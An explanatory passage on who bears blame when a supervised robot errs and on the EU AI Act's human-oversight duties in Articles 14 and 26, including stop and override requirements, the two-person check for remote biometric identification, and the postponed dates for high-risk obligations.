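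A supervisor's blame for an accident should depend on what they could have done. To prevent harm, they must be able to see the error, recognise it and respond in time, and they must have a way to stop the harm. If their verdicts only affect how the robot behaves next time, and they have no other way to intervene, they shouldn't be blamed for the present accident. They may still be responsible for a later one if they carelessly approved the same behaviour many times.

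### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated systems. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

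A right-or-wrong verdict would probably not meet these requirements by itself. If "wrong" only lowers a score in the robot's policy, the overseer can't interrupt the robot. If "wrong" also brings the robot to a safe stop, it comes closer, but the overseer would still need enough information to understand the robot's limits and notice abnormal behavior.

The Act addresses some of Elish's concern, because it puts these duties on companies before an accident happens. Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. But neither article sets the share of errors an overseer must catch, the number of machines one person may supervise, or how long they may watch without a break. A company could give its overseers a stop button and a training course and still expect them to notice errors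 that most people would miss.

For one use, the Act does require more than one person to approve a machine's output. With certain exceptions in policing and border control, nobody may act on an identification made by a remote biometric system, such as one that recognises faces from a distance, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Robotaxis mostly fall outside these rules because the Act leaves motor vehicles to separate EU safety legislation.

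Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for many high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as choosing job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.
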